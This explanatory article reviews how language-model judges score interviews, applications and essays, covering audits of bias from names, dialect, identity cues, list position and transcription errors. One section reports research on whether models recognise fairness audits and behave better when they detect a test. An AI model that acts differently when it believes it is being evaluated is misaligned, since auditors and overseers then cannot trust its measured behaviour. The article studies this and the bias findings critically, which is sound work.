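# How language models judge people from open conversation, and which surface features they reward

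## How a conversation becomes a score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score job interviews, applications and essays. An applicant talks to an interviewing program for half an hour, or records answers to a few set questions, and a model scores the transcript for problem-solving, teamwork or communication. A judge model is a language model that scores or ranks a person from what they said or wrote.

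Much of this material is open conversation, meaning an exchange in which questions such as "tell me about yourself" have no answer key, and people may get different questions and answer at any length. This gives the judge model a lot of latitude, so features that have little to do with ability can affect the score. Five of them recur in audits: a person's name, dialect, second-language English, confident or hesitant phrasing, and length of answer. The usual remedy is a rubric, a written scoring standard that the judge receives along with the answer. Whether a rubric keeps these features from affecting the score, and how anyone could tell, depends on how the conversation is turned into a score.

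### From speech to decision

For *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) gathered 3,890 spoken answers from students in Asia who spoke English as a second language and were practising for job interviews on a commercial platform. When one student described a personal strength, OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, transcribed part of the answer as "I can easily attract others. Point so they will accept to my points". The full stop in the middle probably marks what Whisper interpreted as a pause. The researchers then gave a language model the interview question and the transcript, and instructed it to act as a mentor and give separate marks from 0 to 5 for fluency, coherence, tone, relevance, conciseness and grammar. They used GPT-4 Turbo and older models, all long since superseded, but this arrangement is still common. The models received no audio, so they could judge how smoothly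 the student spoke only from repeated words and odd punctuation.

Those interviews were practice, so the six marks did not lead to any decision. A better example of the later stages is the online recruitment platform micro1, which *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied in two field trials. Its interviews last 30 to 40 minutes and include a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model rates each skill from the transcript and the code on four levels, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and the platform adds a composite score out of 100. For one junior engineering job, applicants earned a pass label if they reached at least "Mid-level" on three technical skills and on soft skills, had two years' experience and cleared an automated proctoring check. About 6,400 people finished the interview and 287 got the label. A human recruiter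 then drew up the shortlist, and a hiring manager made the final decision. Recruiters could open the video and the full transcript but usually did not, so they saw most interviews only as a few short ratings such as "Junior".

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes an older design that does not use a prompted model. Applicants typically record answers to four to six fixed questions, and a transcription service converts the answers to text. A small language model that HireVue has tuned on interview data turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and a statistical model trained on expert human ratings converts the list into a score. Findings about prompted judges do not necessarily apply to a system like this, or vice versa.

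Transcription is the first step at which an irrelevant feature can distort the score. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts the best-known result, from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers across five commercial systems. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found no reliable decline in the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents. Some of the latest still had gaps of 10 percentage points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech, which is what an interview consists of.

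How accurately an applicant's speech is transcribed depends heavily on which recogniser the employer buys. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that one version of Whisper got 7.5 percent of words wrong for US accents and 19.0 percent for Indian ones, while a recogniser from Alibaba's Qwen family got 5.8 and 7.8 percent wrong. HireVue reports error rates of 7 to 10 percent for its supplier across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives one unnamed vendor's own figures as under 10 percent for US speakers and 12 to 22 percent for non-native speakers with accents from other countries.

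*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these transcription errors affect scores in two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. Commercial transcription was less accurate for the disadvantaged group in nearly every comparison, but this produced no meaningful bias in the interview scores. However, the scoring models had been trained on transcripts with the same kind of errors, which gave them a chance to learn which errors to ignore. A general-purpose judge model has had no such chance. In the experiment in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), human viewers gave speakers and their content lower ratings when the subtitles contained errors, whatever the speaker's accent. Neither study tested a prompted judge model, so it remains unclear whether one would respond more like the trained scoring models or the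 human viewers.

Even a perfect transcript removes less information about the speaker than vendors suggest. Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* says its interview scoring does not consider accent or dialect because it uses only text. That is true of accent, apart from transcription errors, but not of dialect, which includes grammar and word choices that remain in the text. The transcript also keeps hedges ("I think", "perhaps"), the length of the answer, and the speaker's name if they give it.

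At the next stage, a feature can affect the model's judgment because the prompt and rubric list it as something to mark, or because the model responds to it unprompted. The final stage determines how much this distortion matters. With a cut-off like micro1's, a slight penalty makes no difference to most applicants, but anyone it moves from "Mid-level" to "Junior" on a single required skill loses the pass label.

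### Construct, proxy and rubric

A construct is the quality that a score should measure, such as problem-solving or writing skill. A proxy is a feature that affects the score but isn't part of the construct. Both ideas come from measurement theory in the social sciences, which Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues apply to judge models in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). They separate random error, which makes a score unreliable, from systematic error, which makes it invalid. Proxies cause systematic error. For example, if a judge takes a point off every hesitant speaker, its scores are consistent but invalid.

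Whether a feature is a proxy depends on what the score is meant to measure. Clear speech is a large part of what a radio station wants from a presenter, so a judge that rewards it is measuring the construct. For a programmer whose job is to write reliable code, clear speech is only a proxy. Hirevue's ordinary interview scores are meant to disregard pronunciation, while its separate English-proficiency score is meant to measure it. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) concerns a language test built on 90-second role-plays about a part-time job. The role-plays sound like job interviews, but the test is meant to measure delivery.

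A rubric is an attempt to write the construct down. A holistic rubric asks for one overall mark against a general description. An analytic rubric splits the mark into criteria, each with its own score and usually its own levels. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, use a grid with a row for each quality, a column for each level and a short description in every cell. The description for the lowest level of autonomy begins "relies on others when problems are encountered". They require descriptions that an interview could prove wrong, and they exclude strongly subjective wording. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which studies a format of short interview scenarios, reports that the model's marks were most accurate and reliable when it scored one criterion at a time, perhaps because this limits the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences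 marks that should be separate.

Rubric adherence is the degree to which a score depends on what the rubric names and on nothing else. It is narrower than fairness. If an employer puts "fluency" into the rubric for a programming job, a judge that marks down halting speech adheres to the rubric completely. Checking the judge won't reveal the problem, because the rubric itself uses fluency as a proxy for programming ability.

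### The paired test

To test whether a feature affects the score, researchers borrow a method from studies of human discrimination. They make a second version of a text, changing only that feature, and have the judge score both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) did this with real applications for teaching jobs, changing the elements that suggest race or gender, such as the name. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compares hedged and confident wordings of interview answers. Both versions show the same ability, so a gap in scores has to come from the feature.

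Suppose a judge scores five answers out of 10, each in a plain and a hedged version:

| Answer | Plain | Hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.6 |

The mean gap is 0.6 points. Whether that is large depends on how widely scores spread, so researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. The standard deviation for the plain versions is 2.0, so the gap is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3 standard deviations. This conversion makes it possible to compare audits that use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations moves an applicant from the middle of the field to about the 38th percentile.

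Five pairs would prove very little, because a judge model can give the same text different marks on different runs, and a few such differences could produce the whole gap. A serious audit needs many pairs and preferably repeated scoring. Making versions that differ in only one respect is harder. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compares the same sentences in four varieties of English, but a language model wrote the two Nigerian versions. Two native speakers checked them, but they are still a model's imitation of how Nigerians write.

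Two other statistics turn up constantly. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together; HireVue reports 0.69 between its scores and those of expert raters. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from which judge did the scoring:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + judge variance + leftover variance)

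An ICC of 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Human graders can fall well short of that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of grading in law, cites a study in which 17 law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, and the ICC for a single professor's grade was .58.

Neither number can reveal a proxy that all the judges share. If six judge models all take a point off hedged answers, they agree with one another, and the formula counts the penalty as a real difference between answers. Correlation with human raters has the same weakness when the raters share the models' prejudice. Chehbouni and colleagues make a similar complaint, that the field treats agreement with people as proof of validity without asking whether the human judgements were valid. A paired test avoids this problem because it doesn't need an outside standard for the score each person deserved.

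### What an exam has that a conversation lacks

Exam answers can be marked against a list of specific checks, which open conversations lack. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, includes a question about the role of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, in muscle contraction. The official answer is split into three checks, each worth a third of the mark: the answer says that ATP supplies energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. A judge using this list has little room to let an opinion of the writer affect the mark.

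In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much reliable grading depends on having an official answer. Six judge configurations graded model-written answers to Taiwanese exam questions. When Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer, reliability barely changed (ICC 0.880 before, 0.888 after). When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Open conversation never has an official answer, so reliability probably drops there too. The size of the drop may differ, because interviewers normally have criteria and Lin did not test criteria without an official answer. Interview criteria are also vaguer. According to the study of mini interviews, a quality such as empathy looks different from one scenario to the next.

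HireVue asks every candidate for a job the same questions. micro1 has an opening question for each skill, but generates follow-ups from the applicant's answers. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates the questions themselves from the applicant's CV and the job description. Two applicants for the same job can then face questions of different difficulty, and their scores will not show it.

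The amount of evidence also varies with how much a person talks. In Stuart and colleagues' system, the judge uses the résumé to assign a probability to each level (low, medium or high) of each quality, then revises these probabilities after every turn. From the résumé alone, it identified the right ability profile for 16.7 percent of simulated applicants, no better than guessing among six. After 12 turns, it was right for 76.1 percent. If an applicant says little, such a judge's estimates stay closer to those it made from the résumé, whatever the applicant's ability. When the judge recalculated its probabilities from scratch using the whole transcript, almost any added remark shifted them, including repetition and plain self-praise. Giving the judge its own previous estimate largely fixed this.

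### What kinds of text the audits used

Most of the evidence on names, dialect and phrasing comes from material simpler than a conversation. The hedging benchmark scores scripted interview answers, Gaebler and colleagues used application documents, and other audits use résumés or student essays. Much of the dialect work uses short texts. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* uses sentences derived from Twitter posts, and *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tests 19 models on brief passages. *Invisible Filters* (2025) is closer to practice because it uses anonymised transcripts of real interviews from Britain and India, but the two groups gave different answers, so a gap between them may partly reflect what people said. Maity and colleagues also collected real speech, but the answers average only about 70 words and stop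 after one question.

None of these paired tests uses live dialogue over several turns, because rewording one answer changes the next question. After two or three turns, the versions differ in much more than the wording. Stuart and colleagues did run full interviews, with a language model playing the applicant. Aka and colleagues had thousands of real applicants in adaptive interviews, but they tested whether the resulting reports helped recruiters choose and did not vary how anyone spoke.

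## Names and other direct signs of identity

A name is the simplest feature to test, because an auditor can change it and leave every other word alone. Economists have run this test on human employers for decades. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out matched résumés and found that white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones (recounted in Kitahara and Yamaguchi, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Audits of judge models have had mixed results. Some found penalties for minority names, others found a small advantage, and a large recent one found no gap that remained after statistical correction.

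### Teaching applications under eight identities

Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. The applicants had recorded answers to questions about their experience, teaching style and hypothetical classroom situations, and speech recognition software transcribed their answers. These transcripts are closer to open conversation than the material used in most name audits, although nobody asked follow-up questions. The judge model read the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and scored the applicant from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire.

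The researchers first used the adverse impact ratio, which New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires. This is one group's pass rate at a given cut-off divided by a comparison group's. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio of 80 percent or lower is a warning sign. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge, the result depended on the cut-off. When only a score of 5 counted as a pass, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better instead, and the gender gap almost vanished. When a 3 was enough, all the groups were nearly level.

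The ratio is hard to interpret partly because the sample is small. Only about 80 of the applicants were Hispanic. If a fifth of them got the top mark, that would be 16 people, and four fewer would lower the ratio from 1.0 to 0.75. A larger sample wouldn't be enough, because the ratio compares different people. The women in this pool may have been better qualified than the men, in which case a fair judge would favour them too.

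*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives the ratios for 11 models in its *Supplemental Material*. The ratios vary a lot, largely because some models give lower scores than others, but almost every model would raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at one cut-off or more. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cut-off is zero.

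To separate bias in the judge from real differences between applicants, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They gave each version a new first name and surname from a list of 20 pairs per group, based on North Carolina voter records. They also changed titles and third-person pronouns to match, including those in applicants' own answers, where teachers often quote what a pupil or colleague said about them. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, so that a historically Black college would not contradict a white-sounding name, and removed mentions of spouses, parenthood and ethnic background. As a check, they asked the models to name each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time.

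The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. These gaps changed the share of applicants who would pass a given cut-off by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs. Marks for the same application varied by around half a point from run to run, so an effect of this size can only be detected across many applications.

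The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow EEOC guidance on discrimination. According to *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), Karvonen and Marks similarly found that anti-bias instructions reduced hiring gaps in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

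### Hireability and character

Gaebler and colleagues asked mainly about hiring, but a judge model with a rubric may also have to score qualities such as leadership or self-discipline. Petter Törnberg tested 39 such judgements in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, using 211 short self-introductions that contained almost nothing about work. In one, after giving a name, the speaker continues, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg inserted 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups, and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person. The gap is the share of yes answers for a minority name minus the share for a white name in the same text.

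| Names | "Hireable": average gap | Models with a positive gap | "Self-disciplined": average gap | Models with a negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | +7.6 points | 19 of 19 | −2.6 points | 18 of 19 |
| Black | +3.1 points | 19 of 19 | −6.0 points | 18 of 19 |
| Asian | +3.0 points | 17 of 19 | −3.1 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 points | 7 of 19 | −2.8 points | 17 of 19 |

Other traits followed familiar stereotypes. Most models more often called people with Asian names intelligent (+4.3 percentage points) but less often called them confident (−3.6 points) or leaders (−3.2 points). Anyone who audited only hireability would miss this, as would an employer who checked only the final recommendation. If a rubric includes leadership, the penalty could lower the total score.

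The evidence for any single gap is weaker than it looks in the table. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The hireability advantage for Arab names was significant in 12 of the 19 models, while the advantage for Black names was positive in all 19 but significant in none. That agreement is still fairly persuasive, but the models were all given the same names and introductions, so a quirk in those materials could skew their results in the same direction. Törnberg chose the names with a text-embedding model, and the Arab list oddly includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh.

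Törnberg suggests that the advantage in hiring is an overcorrection. After initial training, developers train models further to follow instructions and avoid offensive or discriminatory output, and the easiest bias for outsiders to check for is a lower hiring score for a Black-sounding name. Training against that bias could have made the models favour those names in hiring without changing their stereotypes about character. Gaebler and colleagues offer a similar explanation. It is plausible, especially since the same 19 models rated people as less hireable when the text was in African American English, a sign of identity that is harder to audit. But neither study tested it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the further training.

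### An audit that found no reliable gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) suspected that audits disagree because they question models in different ways. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 synthetic profiles for each field from AgentFairBench, a public benchmark by Morla and colleagues, and presented each one under 40 names.

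The models judged the profiles in three formats. In the rating format, they gave one application a priority from 1 to 5. In the deciding format, they answered yes or no, for example on whether to shortlist the person. In the ranking format, they put four applications in order and could declare ties.

Ranking, unlike rating, can make the purpose of the test obvious if the four applications are identical except for the names, and the models tied every such set. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used disguised comparisons, in which the four applications differed in quality. They rotated the names so that, over many sets, each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every list position. No single set looks like a test, but a preference for one group would still show up in the average.

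The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats. One or two of these would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard to all 36. None of the comparisons met that standard. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). Shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

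A null result means little if the audit could not have detected a gap. As one check, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gaps reported in the aid benchmark are about as small as these last two, so the check shows that the method works, but not that it can detect the effects in dispute.

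The better evidence is a limit on how large the gap could be. After 12,000 more placements in disguised hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is less than the 0.067 places that the aid benchmark reported for Asian names. They could also rule out an advantage of more than 0.084 points in hiring ratings. For lending and triage, they had too few ranking data to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid benchmark. The ranking results also apply only when ties are allowed, and a system that must put every applicant in a strict order might behave differently.

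The ratings do suggest some bias, though it is small. Black names had a slight advantage in hiring in four of the five models, and lending showed an advantage of almost the same size. Both are in the same direction as the Texas audit's result. The hiring gap, about 0.04 standard deviations, would move an applicant from the 50th percentile to just under the 52nd. In an exploratory check, the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, and the gap for those two fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

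Morla and colleagues found a similar small effect in their own run of the benchmark, which covered four models and 7,909 decisions. In the hiring results with a consistent order among the groups, candidates whose names suggested a white man scored lowest. The shift was 0.16 to 0.31 times the ordinary variation between repeated calls.

Their first draft had reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake that other audits could easily make. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted this as a substantial disparity. But if random numbers follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two are, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six groups instead of two.

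### Position, and whether models recognise the test

The clearest effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings came from list order, not identity. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places from that position alone. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap, though the data can't establish that position matters more than demographics. An employer who has a model rank applicants in batches should shuffle their order, regardless of their names.

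Their audit also produced a false alarm. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01. A paired test should prevent this confusion between the effect of names and the quality of applications, yet it occurred even though the researchers were looking for it.

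Another possibility is that models behave better when they detect a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it had been for. With multiple-choice answers, the models labeled every transparent comparison a fairness test. But they gave the same label to 70 percent of the disguised comparisons and 74 percent of placebo sets in which race did not vary, so the list of options was evidently suggesting the answer. When the models described the purpose in their own words, their answers mentioned fairness or bias for 89 percent of the transparent comparisons, 2 percent of the disguised ones and none of the single applications.

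This makes a transparent ranking almost useless as an audit. The models also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have been ranking otherwise identical applications as equal rather than hiding a preference once they recognised the test. Ratings of single applications, which Gaebler and colleagues also used, look safer because models rarely seem to identify them as tests. But a model's description of a request is only indirect evidence of how it processed that request.

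### The wording of the job advert

A judge model usually receives the job description along with the application, and the description may change how the model responds to identity. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the advert and kept the candidate's qualifications fixed. They used six small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and stated the candidate's gender or race instead of implying it with a name. The models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to the candidate, from 1 to 10. Job boards make this kind of recommendation, but it is not quite the same as screening applicants.

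Women scored 6.72 when the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 when they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Women were therefore 0.13 points behind men with the competitive wording and 0.42 points ahead with the cooperative wording, so most of the change in the gap comes from the cooperative adverts. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless describe the result as a penalty for women under competitive wording.

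When job adverts stressed equal opportunity, Black candidates scored 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. When adverts asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style", the scores were 6.25 and 6.16. Black candidates lost more than twice as many points as white candidates, which the researchers call a penalty, but they still did not score below white candidates. The wording changed the size of their advantage. Two audits of the same model could therefore report different gaps if only one used an advert that mentions diversity. The models were small and the labels explicit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to names or to stronger models.

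### Anonymised résumés

Many employers remove names before screening. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the signs of identity that remain. They collected 100 real job descriptions from Singapore and had a language model write one résumé without a name for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and either a man or a woman. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The work experience and qualifications stayed the same, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

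Eighteen models judged the résumés in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a version with the extra section and the same résumé without it, in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. In the scoring test, it gave each résumé a mark from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's versions reached the highest mark for the job. Since all the versions were equally qualified, they should have tied for the top mark, but on average they reached it only about 30 percent of the time. Most of that shortfall affected all the groups, so it reflects the models' sensitivity to irrelevant details more than a preference between groups.

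The models ranked résumés with Chinese male details highest overall, and Caucasian ones also did well. Indian candidates came last in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring test. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. When the researchers asked for a short explanation before the verdict, the average gap rose slightly, but it narrowed for some models and widened for others, so requiring reasons is not a dependable remedy.

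A candidate's languages were almost enough on their own to identify ethnicity. Tan and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and scored its accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For ethnicity, it scored 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 after the researchers had removed languages along with other details. Languages didn't help it guess gender, but its score rose from 0.47 to 0.98 as the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies.

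Some of these details may be relevant to the job. A robotics club may suggest technical interest, for example, and a sensible recruiter might give it some weight. Tan and colleagues answer this objection with two findings. The groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, and in a further test with four models, the Chinese-associated version won most often even when the stated language was the only difference. The second finding is the stronger answer, but it doesn't settle the question, because Mandarin may be useful in many Singaporean workplaces even where the advert doesn't ask for it. The details were also deliberately stereotyped, and real applicants mix them more, so the gaps show how models can respond to such signs but not how often real applicants lose out.

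### Different signs, different verdicts

Signs of minority identity helped a little in the Texas audit, but some of them hurt in the Singapore audit. The two can't be compared directly because they differ in country, groups and models. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) held more of these factors constant in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts, using the same questions about health, pay and the law, and signalled that the user was Black or white in four ways: with a first name, with an explicit label, with a history of earlier conversations, or by rewriting the question in African American English. The models gave advice rather than scoring people, but the right answer never depended on the user's race.

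In eight of the nine combinations of three subjects and three models, at least two of the signals led to opposite results on which race did better, with differences too large to put down to chance. Tonneau and colleagues took the majority direction in each combination as the reference. An auditor who had used only one signal would have got the direction wrong 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. Names produced almost no gap between Black and white users. Dialect and conversation history most often departed from the majority direction.

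One reason is that models don't always infer the identity that a signal is meant to convey. Given the choice of Black, white or unknown, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99 percent of the time from an explicit label, but only 9 to 36 percent from a name, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues got much better recognition, but they used highly distinctive full names and surrounded them with matching details. A small difference in results between names may therefore mean that a model treats groups equally, or that it rarely inferred the group from the name. Signals also change other features of the prompt. A conversation history, for instance, makes the prompt longer and more complex, and Tonneau and colleagues found that reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

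Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested seven models with six ways of signalling age, gender or race and reached a milder version of the same conclusion. The models' average answers correlated strongly across signals, but the differences between groups changed enough to alter an audit's findings. Explicit statements of identity produced larger gaps between groups than subtler signals did. Applicants rarely state their race in an interview, so audits that rely on explicit statements probably overstate the gaps that would occur in practice.

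### Whether removing names is enough

Gaebler and colleagues tried removing names, pronouns, titles, colleges and the other direct indicators from their Texas applications, then had GPT-3.5 score them again. Individual scores changed, but the adverse impact ratios stayed much the same. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict each applicant's race and gender from the text. It was very accurate, and almost as accurate on the redacted applications as on the originals. Former jobs can reveal gender, for example, and dialect can reveal race.

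Removing names guarantees a good result on a name-swap test, because a name can't affect a judge model's scores if it isn't in the input. But an employer could pass this test while its model still gave people lower scores for the languages they speak. Names are worth removing because it is easy to do and a name has no bearing on ability. The benefit will be small, though, since names have only a small effect on hiring scores in recent models.

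Removing other signs of identity is harder in a conversation than on a résumé. An employer can delete the hobbies section of a résumé without losing much. But if an applicant answers a question about teamwork by describing how they organised food distribution at a temple, the sign of ethnicity and the evidence of teamwork are in the same sentence.

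## Dialect

A transcript without a name or accent still contains the speaker's grammar and word choice. African American English, the dialect most audits use, follows systematic rules, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) explains. For example, the uninflected "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" marks a feeling that recurs. Readers have to infer this from context in the standard version, "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

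Judge models react to dialect much more strongly than to names. A Black-sounding name slightly raises hireability ratings, but African American English lowers them. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from dialect itself, because many of the paired texts also differ in how casual they are.

### Judging character from a tweet

Sociolinguists measure attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and say what they think of each speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They put a tweet in African American English into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. They then repeated this with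 a standard English version of the tweet. If "lazy" is more probable after the first version than after the second, the model associates laziness with the dialect, since neither prompt mentions race.

The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, its top five adjectives were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Models matched speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist.

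The study's longer preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. Models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of the tweets in African American English and 62.1 percent of those in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of the tweets in African American English and 22.8 percent of those in standard English.

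Newer models replaced all of these long ago. Guessing someone's character from one tweet is also very different from scoring an interview, because a judge with half an hour of evidence about a person's work has less need to rely on a stereotype.

### Short introductions

Petter Törnberg's dialect experiment, in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, is more recent and closer to hiring. It used the same 19 models as the names experiment. Törnberg prepared 15 pairs of short self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each pair with one version in standard English and one in African American English. The dialect versions made the same statements but used up to nine documented features, such as habitual "be", double negatives, "ain't" and leaving out "is" or "are". The models answered 14 yes-or-no questions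 about the introductions and two about the messages, giving about 144,000 usable answers.

The gap is again a difference in the share of yes answers (the yes-rate), here dialect minus standard English. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called the speaker hireable 80.8 percent of the time in standard English and 54.3 percent of the time in dialect, a gap of −26.5 percentage points. The averages across all the models were:

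| Question | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14.2 | 14 of 19 |
| Attended university | −6.1 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry (messages) | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
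| Toxic (messages) | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

A gap in yes-rates shows how many answers changed, not how far the model's opinion moved. The models had to answer yes if a statement was more likely than not to be true, so if a model's estimate of the chance that someone is hireable falls from 55 to 45 percent, its answer switches from yes to no. If that happens for three texts in ten, the gap is 30 points, even though a score out of 100 might have fallen by only a few points. A large fall that doesn't cross the threshold leaves the yes-rate unchanged.

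The gap is largest for professional tone, where it is also hardest to interpret. A question about professional tone is mostly a question about register, the style of language people use in a particular setting, and many American workplaces treat standard English as the professional register. A model's "no" in response to "ain't" may simply reflect that convention. Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. That is true of the dialect's merits as a language, but a model's answer can reflect a workplace convention without implying that the dialect is inferior.

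"Educated speaker" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean someone who sounds educated. The models seem to have taken it to mean this, since they were only 6.1 points less likely to say the dialect speakers had been to university.

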